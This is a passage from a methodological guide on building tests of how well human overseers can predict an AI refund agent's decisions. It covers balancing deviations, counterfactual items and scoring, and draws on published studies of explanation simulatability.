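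Sorting is harder when the agent rarely deviates from the policy, because an agent that deviates on 1% of requests yields only about 20 deviations in 2,000. Mistakes by the person applying the policy also matter more. If that person gets 2% of cases wrong and the agent deviates on 10% of requests, about 36 of the 1,800 policy-following decisions will look like deviations, alongside 196 real ones. With the 1% agent, about 40 false deviations would outnumber 20 real ones. A second person should therefore check every apparent deviation before it becomes an item.

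### How far the task-solving shortcut gets a rater

A rater who takes the task-solving shortcut, answering every item as the policy requires, scores 90% on random requests. On the balanced set, that rater gets all 20 policy-following items right and all 20 deviations wrong, and scores 50%. People may still take the shortcut on a balanced set, but it no longer helps them score above chance.

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) shows how strong the habit is. Participants predicted which of two categories, such as barn or flagpole, an image classifier would choose for a picture. The classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the pictures, so a person who always named the true category would have scored 33% overall. The 76 participants who saw no explanations predicted 85% of the classifier's correct outputs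 but only 33% of its errors. They got no feedback during the task, so they had little chance to learn where the classifier went wrong.

The habit was stronger for familiar subjects. Seven other people had rated each pair of categories for familiarity, based on whether they could tell the two apart. When a pair was more familiar, participants predicted the classifier's correct outputs better and its errors worse. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes a general account of this, in which people project their own beliefs onto an AI system and revise them when its explanation differs from the one they would have given. Expertise in a task might therefore make an AI's errors harder to foresee, but Yang and colleagues compared easy and hard pictures, not experts and novices, so they didn't test this directly.

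### What balancing costs

Imagine two raters who have both worked with the refund agent. Rater A predicts 95% of the policy-following cases and 20% of the deviations, while rater B predicts 80% and 60%. Each rater's overall score is a weighted average:

score = w × (accuracy on policy-following cases) + (1 − w) × (accuracy on deviations)

Here w is the share of policy-following cases in the set. For simplicity, assume that each rater does equally well on approvals and refusals.

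| Rater | Policy-following cases | Deviations | Random requests (w = 0.9) | Balanced set (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the policy | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| A | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 78% | 70% |

A scores higher than B when the agent follows the policy in more than about 73% of the set's cases, and B scores higher below that. On random requests, both do worse than someone who has never seen the agent, because they sometimes predict deviations that don't happen.

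If the shop wants someone to forecast which of next week's requests the agent will approve, random requests give the right weighting, since they match what the agent will receive. An overseer who has to catch bad decisions needs to do well on deviations. If each rater checks only the requests where they expect a deviation, then out of 1,000 random requests, A would check 65 and find 20 of the 100 deviations, while B would check 240 and find 60. B is the better overseer if catching one more deviation is worth more than about four extra checks. Neither the random nor the balanced score reflects that tradeoff.

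The tester should therefore report accuracy on policy-following cases and on deviations separately, so that readers can calculate the score for a different mix. The two subscores also distinguish raters who get the same overall score on a balanced test. Someone who knows only the policy and someone who guesses at random would both score about 50% overall, but the first would get all of the policy-following cases right and none of the deviations, while the second would get about half of each.

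The mix of correct and incorrect outputs in a test can affect whether an explanation appears to help. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, people who saw example images and heat maps predicted more of the classifier's errors than people without explanations (44% against 33%) but fewer of its correct outputs (79% against 85%). The test had two errors for every correct output, and the people with explanations scored higher overall, at 55% against 50%. If the classifier had been right 90% of the time and people had predicted errors and correct outputs at the same rates, those with explanations would have scored lower on randomly chosen inputs, at about 75% against 80%.

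A tester can also give raters a balanced set and reweight the results to estimate how they would score on random requests. Each cell needs its own weight; wrongful approvals, for example, are 2% of the sample but a quarter of the items. With 40 items, B's estimated score on random requests has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 9 points, compared with 6 or 7 if the tester had drawn all the items at random. But the standard error of B's accuracy on deviations falls from about 24 points to about 11, because the balanced set has 20 deviations instead of four.

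Reweighting assumes that raters would answer the same way whatever the mix of items. They may not, because someone who knows that half the items are deviations will probably predict deviations more often than they would at work. Hase and Bansal told participants about the balancing and checked that they understood it. If a tester doesn't tell raters, their answers will depend on their own ideas of how often the agent errs. Either approach can be reasonable, but every rater needs the same instructions. Differences in how often raters expect deviations may also explain part of the gap between A and B. A predicts deviations on 6.5% of random requests and B on 24%, when the true rate is 10%.

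### Questions without a right answer

If a question has no right answer, a rater can't predict the model's answer by solving the task, and the tester doesn't need to balance items the model gets right and wrong. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tests explanation methods with such questions. They are yes-or-no questions about unusual scenarios, covering 12 topics that include moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. The task is to predict how likely the target model is to answer yes.

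The researchers also deliberately made the questions hard. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 write several hundred scenario templates per topic, each with five blanks to fill in, and kept the 15 per topic for which new answers were hardest to predict from old ones. This filtering removes easy items, but the remaining set no longer represents the inputs a system would receive in real use, so a rater's score on it doesn't estimate how often their predictions would be right in practice.

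Removing the right answer doesn't stop people from projecting their own views onto the model. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had 300 people make choices in nine economic problems, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, would choose on behalf of a user, and earned a bonus for coming within 10% of its average choice. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Individual predictions also leaned toward the participant's own choice. The researchers describe this with a model that can be written as:

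prediction = average human choice + ρ × (own choice − average human choice) + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

A person who predicts the AI perfectly has r = 1 and ρ = 0. The data ruled out both values for the participants. They underestimated how much GPT-4o differed from people in general and overestimated how much it resembled them personally.

On questions without right answers, a rater whose preferences happen to match the target model's could do well without knowing anything about it. To detect this, a tester can ask raters for their own answers in a separate part of the test, as He and colleagues did, and check how accurately they predict the model on items where their answers differ from its. Most tests for overseers also need questions with right answers, because an overseer's job is to catch errors.

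### Errors that raters share with the model

Balancing protects against raters who solve the task perfectly, but not against raters who make the same mistakes as the target model. The clearest evidence for this comes from experiments that used language models instead of people as raters.

*ConSim* uses such a setup to compare explanation methods. For each combination of dataset and target model, the researchers chose 40 texts, half of which the target model had classified correctly. They split the texts at random into 20 for the predictor to study and 20 for it to predict. The predictor was GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, and running 24,560 variations cost about $7. Explanations made no clear difference when the predictor could see class names such as "surgeon", apparently because it classified the texts itself. When the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", explanations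 clearly helped. The researchers acknowledged having no proof that human raters would rank the explanation methods in the same order.

In September 2026, a team again led by Antonin Poché published a replication, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. It used six datasets, with one target model for each and 50 random draws of 40 texts. The ranking of explanation methods was broadly the same as before. The team then added two kinds of explanation, word importance scores and written justifications, and compared four language models as predictors: Qwen-3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4.

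In one condition, the predictor received only a description of the task and the class names, yet it scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Half the items were errors by the target model, so always giving the right answer would have scored 0.5. Even a predictor that matched the target model on every item the model answered correctly would need another 0.2 from the errors to reach 0.7, so it must match at least 0.2 / 0.5 = 40% of them.

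A predictor can probably match some of the target model's errors because those errors aren't random. A short biography may fit both "physician" and "surgeon", or the dataset's label may be wrong, and many readers would then give the same answer as the target model, even though it is marked wrong. This pattern did not appear on IMDB film reviews. There, the predictors usually named the true sentiment and matched the target model only about half the time, as expected if they were just solving the task on a balanced set.

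Adding explanations changed scores little. For three of the four predictors, the best-performing kind of explanation generally raised scores by one to three points, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with explanations than without. Very different explanations could produce the same score. One method associated "dentist" with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". The average score was 0.712 with either method on a set of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Instructing the predictor to imitate another classifier, even where the predictor would disagree, generally lowered its score. The researchers conclude that the predictors relied mainly on prior knowledge of the task, but not that they ignored the explanations entirely.

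### The leak created by hiding class names

*ConSim* hid the class names to block the shortcut, but this created a different one. The replication team tested a dummy explanation that only named the class the target model had predicted. It barely helped when the class names were visible, as expected. When they were hidden, it revealed that "Class_0" meant "surgeon", and its average score was about 2 points above the best real explanation method and 14 points above no explanation. Hiding the class names inside the explanations as well would not fully solve the problem, because synonyms can reveal the same information.

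Explanations can also leak the answer more directly. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. They therefore calculated the gain from explanations separately for cases with and without a leak, and weighted the two results equally.

A test of people can have the same problem. If the study material in the wine and mushroom experiment had mentioned stomach pain, participants could have worked out whether "Type 1" or "Type 2" meant poisonous and used what they knew about mushrooms. Hiding the names also makes the test partly a puzzle that an overseer won't face at work.

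### Which lessons apply to people

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* ends with recommendations for tests that use language models as predictors:

- Over-sample the target model's errors.
- Include a baseline that deliberately leaks the class names.
- Use several language models, preferably strong ones, and report results for each.
- Use enough random draws for stable estimates, and report the size of effects as well as their statistical significance.
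- Choose new or difficult tasks that the predictor can't easily solve from its training.

Over-sampling errors makes sense for human raters too, because the arithmetic is the same and people also take the shortcut. Checking for leaks also makes sense, since a person can decode a hidden label as well as a language model can. Choosing difficult tasks is less useful for testing overseers, because the test has to include easy decisions if the job involves them.

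It is unclear whether people match a model's errors as often as these predictors did. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may share more errors with one another than with people. Participants in the image experiment who saw no explanations matched a third of the classifier's errors, but that figure isn't comparable because they did a different task and chose between only two categories. The replication also used language models that had at most 15 billion parameters, didn't reason step by step, and were far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

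A tester can look for errors that people and the agent share by giving the items to people who know the refund policy but have never seen the agent. Suppose a smudged receipt leads both the agent and most of these people to misread the date. Correctly predicting that the agent will wrongly refuse the refund is then weak evidence that a rater understands the agent, so the tester can drop the item.

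### Reference predictors

A rater's score is easier to interpret next to the scores of simple predictors on the same items. Every test should report scores for at least three such predictors.

The majority answer is the target model's most common output. Always answering "approve" would score 64% on random refund requests and 50% on the balanced set. In the experiment with spaceship landings, students predicted the AI no better than someone who always answers "success".

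The correct answer shows how far the task-solving shortcut alone would get a rater.

A language model that predicts without seeing explanations shows how well a predictor can do with only general ability and the study material. Researchers who compare explanations already use such baselines. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a separate predictor for each kind of explanation and another without any. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* has people and language models predict in two phases to test whether explanations improve their predictions. When the test is for people, the tester can run the language model once with only the refund policy and once with the same examples that raters study. The difference between the two scores shows how much the model can learn from the examples.

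Additional reference predictors can be useful. Mills and colleagues scored predictions by their distance from the target model's actual probabilities, so zero is perfect. For their two target models, always predicting the average probability scored 0.15 and 0.17. GPT-4, given ten examples per question and no explanations, scored 0.10 and 0.08. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, achieved most of the same improvement, scoring 0.11 and 0.09.

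GPT-4 also outperformed the study's ten human labelers on almost all the topics and explanation types compared. A rater can therefore understand an agent fairly well and still predict it less accurately than a language model. But if an overseer with months of experience does no better than a language model given 20 examples, the score gives the employer little evidence that the experience helped. Using language models from more than one developer would be wise, since a model closely related to the target might share its errors.

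### How much raters may study beforehand

Studies have given predictors very different amounts of information. Popowski and colleagues gave people none, while Hase and Bansal gave them 16 examples to study and remember. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble retaining what they had learned. Mills and colleagues gave predictors the ten study examples most similar to each question.

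If raters get no study material, their scores reflect what they already know about the target model, which suits a test of current overseers. Candidates who have never seen the refund agent need examples of its decisions, so their scores will also reflect how quickly they learn. General experience with AI may not make up for a lack of examples, since He et al. found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI predicted GPT-4o's choices more accurately.

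A small random set of examples may teach raters nothing about the agent's errors. If the agent deviates on 10% of requests, 16 random decisions have a 19% chance of including no deviations. With 50 decisions, the chance is below 1%. Over-sampling deviations solves this but makes the agent look less reliable than it is, so the tester should tell raters the true rate.

The study examples also shouldn't be so similar to the test items that raters can copy the answers. Mills and colleagues made their scenarios by filling in blanks, and reserved some of the words and phrases for the test questions. Copying the target model's answer to the most similar study question then worked poorly, scoring 0.21 and 0.16, compared with 0.15 and 0.17 for always predicting the average. For the refund agent, the tester could use clothing returns as study examples and include both clothing and electronics in the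 test. A rater who has learned that the agent refuses expensive claims should do well on both, while one who has only memorized its decisions about coats will do worse on electronics.

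## Writing counterfactual items

The change a tester makes to an input determines what a counterfactual item measures. For example, the refund agent approved the $40 coat request. If the tester changes only the coat's color, the agent will almost certainly approve again, and a rater can answer correctly by repeating the first decision. If the tester removes the receipt, the agent will probably refuse, as the policy requires, and anyone who has read the policy can predict that. If the tester raises the amount to $400, a rater has to know something about the agent itself to predict that it will refuse. The score of a rater who knows only the policy therefore depends on how many items of each kind the test includes.

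Researchers have created counterfactual inputs by asking language models for related questions, swapping single words, and pairing similar records from existing data. Some remove steps from a model's written reasoning instead of changing its input.

### Questions written to fit an explanation

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* used language models to write changed questions to match an explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 first answered yes-or-no questions and explained their answers. The same two models then wrote ten related questions for each explanation, with instructions to ask only questions whose answers a reader could confidently guess. For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer yes when asked whether pork belly is also hard to find there,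 but it answered no.

Annotators who had passed an 11-question exam read each new question and gave the answer that the explanation implied, or reported that they could not tell. They could infer an answer to about 59% of the questions. The researchers dropped the rest and calculated two measures:

- Simulation precision is the share of the remaining questions on which people's inference matched the model's actual answer.
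- Simulation generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of the remaining questions. An explanation that humans don't eat meat applies to more varied questions than an explanation that Muslims don't eat pork, so it is more general.

Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment had no condition without explanations, so it can't show how much of this accuracy came from the explanations rather than general knowledge. But a separate check showed that the annotators followed the explanations. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

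Plausible explanations were no more precise than implausible ones. Other annotators rated how factually correct and coherent each explanation was, and these ratings correlated with precision at only about 0.02. Noise in the ratings can't account for this, because different annotators' ratings of the same explanations correlated at almost 0.4. The Casablanca explanation, for example, is factually correct and coherent but leads readers to the wrong prediction. A tester who shows explanations to raters therefore can't judge an explanation's usefulness by how convincing it sounds.

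In a test of people, it is fairer to require an answer to every item and ask for a confidence rating separately than to allow "cannot tell", because people can raise their precision by skipping items they're unsure of. Suppose Ana answers only the 10 items she feels sure of, out of 20, and gets 9 right, while Ben answers all 20 and gets 15 right. Precision is 90% for Ana and 75% for Ben. But if Ana had guessed on her other 10 items and got half of them right, she would have had 14 correct answers, one fewer than Ben. "Cannot tell" makes sense in a test of explanations, because an explanation shouldn't lose credit on questions it doesn't address. It is also more useful in a pilot, where it reveals items that don't give people enough information.

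Writing items to fit an explanation also weakens a test of overseers. If the refund agent explains its approvals by citing the 30-day limit and the receipt, questions based on that explanation will vary the date and the receipt but never the amount, which affects the agent's decisions even though it doesn't mention it. The tester would then miss the behavior an overseer most needs to know about.

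### Predicting features of a text

When a model writes text instead of choosing between two answers, nobody can predict its exact words. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore checked whether particular features appeared in the output. They had GPT-4 Turbo summarize news articles, answer medical questions from a Taiwanese health website, and explain each response. An explanation might be that a summary should mention the key event and include quotes.

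GPT-4 Turbo then split each explanation into small units, such as "key event" and "quotes", and wrote three new inputs to which the explanation should apply. Students checked which units applied to each new input and which appeared in the model's new output. Precision was the share of units that appeared in the output, counting only inputs to which every unit applied. It was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice.

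Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that medical advice is harder to predict because it depends on small details. A model's advice to someone with chest pain during exercise might be to warm up properly, but if the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the advice might be to stop taking it. The method also worked less well on medical advice, where GPT-4 Turbo split only 57% of the explanations correctly, compared with 96% for news.

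Nobody in this experiment made a prediction, so the calculation assumes that a reader would expect the model to do everything its explanation mentions. The experiment also had no comparison without explanations, and most people would expect a news summary to mention the key event even without an explanation.

Still, asking about features is a practical way to write items. If the refund agent also writes a reply to the customer, an item could ask whether its reply to the $400 request will offer store credit. Two people should be able to agree on whether a reply contains the feature, and the feature has to vary. If the agent apologizes in 95% of its replies, asking whether it will apologize is a poor test of how well a rater can predict it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* suggests another format, in which people pick the model's real output from a set that includes fakes. The fakes should differ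 from the real output in the feature being tested but match its style, or raters may recognize the agent's writing without knowing what it would decide.

### Pairs of similar records

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) mostly paired existing records instead of inventing changes. They used six tabular datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and employee turnover. The employee data were synthetic and the other five datasets contained real records. They sorted numbers into ranges, such as ages 40 to 50, and then paired records that differed in at most two features. For a seventh dataset, a program generated moral dilemmas about self-driving cars and paired those that differed only in how many people of each kind were involved. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset, for a total of 7,000.

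The study tested 18 target models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For example, a target model read a description of a patient, judged whether the patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other language models, the predictors, each saw that case and the target model's answer, then predicted the target model's answer to a second case, both with and without the explanation.

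A gain of five points means more when there is little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divided the simulatability gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors' average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%. They gained 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, a normalized gain of about 35%, which means their average error rate fell by about a third.

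Explanations from all 18 target models improved predictions, with normalized gains from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for a small Gemma 3 model. The average gain also varied by dataset, from 6% on the moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Normalized gain becomes unstable when people or models already predict well. If accuracy without explanations is 95%, a one-point rise counts as a 20% gain.

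A predictor also cannot reach a normalized gain of 100% if the target model answers inconsistently. Mayne and colleagues ran two target models repeatedly and calculated the normalized gain of a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer. It would be 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with actual gains of about 35% for both. Randomness therefore explains some, but not most, of the remaining errors.

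Some explanations suggested the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight or four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both cases. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% to 15% of cases for the ten target models whose results they list. But the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before they read the explanation, so some of these errors may have had other causes.

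An item like the swapped dilemma can be valuable if raters have had a chance to see how the model behaves, because those who noticed the pattern will discount the explanation. Otherwise, the item penalizes careful readers for following the only evidence they have.

### Three faults to avoid

Mayne and colleagues criticize earlier ways of making counterfactuals for three faults:

- **The change is too small.** Most earlier methods varied one thing at a time, which can't show whether an explanation captures how several features combine to affect a decision.
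- **The change is irrelevant or incoherent.** Random word insertions often don't matter to the decision, and automatic edits can produce impossible cases. One earlier method changed a breast cancer patient's age to 30–39 but left a statement that she went through menopause at 40 or later.
- **The change tests outside knowledge.** In one example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a model reasons that a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1 gram. The new question asks whether a pea would balance a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a person has to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs, which its explanation doesn't mention.

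Single changes are more useful in a test of people than this criticism suggests. If a rater gets the $400 item wrong, the tester knows that the rater misjudged the effect of the amount. If the item had also removed the receipt, the tester couldn't tell which change caused the error. But a test made only of single changes could overrate people who know what each feature does but can't combine those effects. Arora and colleagues gave this explanation for why some of their participants could flip a model's output but not predict it. A sensible test would use mostly single changes, add some double ones, and score the two kinds separately.

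Pairing real requests is a good way to avoid incoherent changes, but it favors common cases. In the six table datasets, Mayne and colleagues skipped any record with fewer than ten close neighbors, and unusual records are most likely to have few. A shop that did the same might have plenty of pairs of coat returns but none involving a gift from a wedding registry, and it would have to write those items by hand.

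Larger changes also make explanations less useful. When Mayne and colleagues let paired records differ in up to one, three or five features, the normalized gain fell with each increase in the limit. A changed request that shares little with the original is in effect a forward-simulation item, because the rater can infer almost nothing about the agent's second decision from its first.

### Explanations that mainly help with the task

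An explanation can improve predictions without revealing anything specific to the target model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another developer's model that had given the same answer. This reduced the normalized gain by only 2 to 4 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. They take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but most of the gain remained when the explanations came from other models.

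*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, published in June 2026, supports the same conclusion. It compares feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most influenced an answer, with rationales that the target models wrote. The experiment used three small target models and 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. The predictor was another language model, GPT-5-mini. Each "counterfactual" was another question about the same passage, not an edited version of the first.

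The predictor's accuracy, measured by exact matches with the target model's answer, rose by 18 to 24 points when the predictor saw the target model's step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose by 10 to 17 points when the predictor saw the most influential sentence from the passage, but hardly changed when it saw only the most influential word or phrase. Justifications that the target models wrote after answering added 3 to 4 points, and rewriting the attributions in more fluent language added about 2 points.

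Step-by-step reasoning from Llama 3, one of the target models, improved predictions of Llama 3's own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18 points. Much of the reasoning's value therefore seems to come from information about the passage. In one example, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the new question is when that office was founded. A predictor that reads this can tell that any sensible model would decline to answer.

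For human raters, this is another form of the task-solving shortcut. A tester can check for it by showing some raters the agent's explanation and others a shop clerk's explanation of the same decision. If both groups improve equally, the agent's explanation probably taught them about refunds rather than about the agent.

### Seven kinds of change, tested on people

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compares seven ways of changing a question and includes a study with people. The researchers started with yes-or-no questions that require some factual reasoning. Language models freely wrote related questions for three of the seven sets of changed questions. For the other four, the researchers made controlled changes based on philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, such as being relevant and giving the right amount of information.

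The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. They predicted GPT-4's answers to changed versions of 50 questions after seeing its answers to the originals. For each prediction, they had to choose yes or no, rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and write a short reason. They then saw the same items again with GPT-4's explanation. The researchers scored 100 predictions for each kind of change in each round.

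| Kind of change | Example | How often the model's answer changed | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | Free choice | 50% | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | Free choice | 53% | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | Free choice | 52% | 58% | 58% |
| Condition reversed | Would Mount Fuji stick out of the Sea of Japan *if the sea were 4,000 meters higher*? | 53% | 36% | 40% |
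| Facts added | Is this animal a good pet, *given that it is a large wild tiger*? | 35% | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | Could a cheetah outrun a *sports car* (originally "car")? | 40% | 76% | 80% |
| Quantity word changed | Do *some* (originally "all") birds fly? | 40% | 82% | 84% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. The researchers give no interval. Treating all the answers as independent gives a rough 95% interval from a 3-point loss to a 7-point gain. Accounting for people answering the same items twice might narrow the interval, but the repetition also means that some of the improvement could come from practice.

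Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38. An overseer who reacts to explanations this way would feel far more confident in their predictions but be right about as often as before, so they might check fewer of the agent's decisions.

With explanations, people's simulation accuracy fell slightly on the questions GPT-3.5 wrote, stayed the same on Llama 3.3's and rose by one point on GPT-4's. These results don't fit the abstract's claim that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both language models and people, although the abstract adds that the size and stability of the gains vary. The body of the paper more accurately describes the human gains as modest and uneven.

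The kind of change mattered far more than the explanation. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82% depending on the kind of change, a range much too wide to be chance with 100 predictions per row. Two testers who used different kinds of change could therefore test the same people on the same model and reach opposite conclusions about how well those people understand it.

Participants' written reasons suggest that an explanation helps when it states a rule they can apply to the new question. They had more trouble when the new question introduced a condition that the explanation didn't address, and sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. One participant saw that GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and so predicted that GPT-4 would judge police officers' work dangerous. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each pattern was.

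### Why language models were poor stand-ins

The gains were much larger when language models made the predictions, averaging about 30 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1. But unlike the human participants, the language models could decline to guess, and the researchers counted declining as wrong. Explanations made them decline less often, which raised their scores even where their predictions were no better.

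The effect is large. Without explanations, GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed on 44% of the items in one set; with them, it guessed on 77%. Its score rose from 36% to 66%, although its accuracy on the items where it guessed rose only from 81% to 85%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to guess, its score would have risen from about 64% to 77%, less than half the actual gain.

The language models' predictions also often differed from people's. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same prediction as the human participants on about 60% of items, and GPT-4.1 on about 57%, where chance agreement would be 50%. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but in that experiment everyone had strict instructions to judge only what an explanation implied. When people can predict however they like, a language model's answers don't seem to be a good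 guide to theirs. A tester can use a language model to find badly worded items, but needs people to find out how hard an item is.

### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information one sees. In a counterfactual item, that information is the model's original answer, so a rater who anchors on it will too often predict that the model will give the same answer.

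The paper on the seven kinds of change measured anchoring only in language models, by how often their prediction matched the target model's original answer. When GPT-4's original answer was wrong, its explanations made the predicting models repeat that answer less often, by 20 to 30 percentage points on questions written by language models and by at most 15 points on the others. However, this measure also counts correct predictions in cases where the target model's answer stayed the same.

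For people, the only evidence is in their written reasons. Some participants wrote that the new question was so similar to the original that GPT-4 would probably answer the same way. The study's instructions had listed this as a typical way to reason, so participants may have relied on it more than they would have otherwise.

Mayne and colleagues' predictors made the opposite mistake. When the target model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. A tester should therefore report accuracy separately for items where the agent's decision changes and items where it doesn't, because anchoring lowers accuracy only on the first group and reading too much into edits lowers it only on the second.

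The share of items on which the model's answer changes also affects the overall score. Someone who always repeated the original answer would score about 65% on questions with added facts and 47% on those with a reversed condition, going by the rates in the table. This probably accounts for part of the difference in participants' accuracy between the two kinds, but not all of it, because the actual difference was 40 points. (The rates describe the question sets as a whole, so they may not match the items that participants saw.)

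Hase and Bansal dealt with this by having the model's output change on about half their items. For the refund agent, the tester also has to consider whether a rater could predict the change from the policy. Otherwise the agent's decision might change only when the policy requires it, and a rater who knows the policy would get every item right. The table shows four changes to the approved $40 request and how two simple strategies would do on each.

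| Change | Policy requires | Agent's new decision | Repeating the first decision | Following the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt removed | Refuse | Refused | Wrong | Right |
| Coat's color changed | Approve | Approved | Right | Right |
| Amount raised to $400 | Approve | Refused | Wrong | Wrong |
| Purchase moved back to 32 days ago | Refuse | Approved | Right | Wrong |

If the test has equal numbers of all four kinds, both strategies score 50%, and so does always predicting a change. Some items should also start with a claim the system refused, such as one for $400 that the tester then lowers to $40, to check that raters can predict changes in both directions.

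Some kinds are much harder to find than others. In the earlier sample of 2,000 requests, the agent approved 40 of the 600 that it should have refused, or about 7%. If the agent treats edited requests similarly, the tester would need to try about 150 edits that call for a refusal to find ten that the agent still approves.

The tester also has to make sure that the edit caused the change. If the agent approves a request nine times out of ten, two runs on the same request will give different decisions 18% of the time. Comparing a single run on the original with a single run on the edited version would therefore show many changes that the edit didn't cause. The tester can remove most of these by running each version ten times and keeping only items where the agent gives the same decision at least nine times on each version.

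### A checklist applied to three items

The three draft items below all start from the approved $40 request. The answers are invented, like the agent.

| Check | Amount raised to $400 | Purchase moved back to 32 days ago | Customer now writes that the receipt is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the changed request coherent? | Yes, some coats cost $400 | Yes | No, the receipt is still attached |
| Is it clear which behavior the item tests? | Yes, how the agent treats large claims | Yes, how it treats slightly late returns | No, it could be missing receipts or contradictory requests |
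| Can raters answer without unrelated facts? | Yes | Yes, because the item gives the number of days | Yes |
| Does anything in the item reveal the new decision? | No | No | No |
| How often did the agent approve the original and the changed request? | 10 of 10, then 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, then 10 of 10 | 10 of 10, then 6 of 10 |
| Which simple strategy gives the right answer? | Neither | Repeating the first decision | Impossible to tell without a stable answer |

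The $400 item passes every check. The 32-day item is also sound, but someone who always repeats the first decision will get it right, so the test needs enough items like the $400 one to offset it.

The lost-receipt item is faulty because the tester edited the customer's message but forgot to remove the attachment, much like the automatic edit that changed a patient's age but not her menopause. The agent's decision on the contradictory request is close to a coin toss, so even a rater who understands the agent well could easily get the item wrong. The tester can repair the item by removing the attachment as well and running the agent another ten times. If the agent then refuses every time, the item has a reliable answer, but a rater can work it out from the policy alone.

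## Recording and scoring predictions

A rater may think the refund agent will probably refuse a $400 claim. A yes-or-no answer doesn't record the rater's doubt, and right-or-wrong scoring gives a lucky guess the same mark as a well-founded prediction. Other formats record more, but they require more work from raters or the tester.

### Response formats

| Format | Question about the refund agent | Main cost |
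|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Will the agent approve this request? | A coin toss is right half the time |
| Several options | Will it pay a refund, offer store credit, ask for more information or refuse? | The tester has to find wrong options that are plausible |
| Ranking | Put these four actions in order, from most to least likely | It is slow, and the answer key needs an order too |
| Probability | In how many of 100 runs would the agent approve? | Raters need practice in using percentages |
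| Free text | What will the agent write to the customer? | Someone has to judge whether each prediction matches the reply |

Questions about features of a reply, which avoid much of the work that free text requires, can also be multiple-choice. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses this format to test automated monitoring methods. For each prompt, it asks five questions about the model's upcoming response, such as what its topic will be and which words it will open with. The researchers sampled the model several times to make the answer key.

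Raters can also give predictions in forms that fall between a yes-or-no answer and an exact percentage. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked language models about the same patient's risk of kidney disease in several ways: as a number from 0 to 1, as one of five ranges, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a decision about screening. Ranges are probably the easiest of these to adapt for raters who dislike exact percentages. Verbal labels are harder to score, because "somewhat likely" may mean 60% to one rater and 80% to another.

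Asking about 100 runs also makes the question clearer. A rater who says "70%" may mean that the agent is inconsistent and approves this request 70% of the time, or that the agent always gives the same decision and the rater is 70% sure that it will approve.

### Giving credit for near misses

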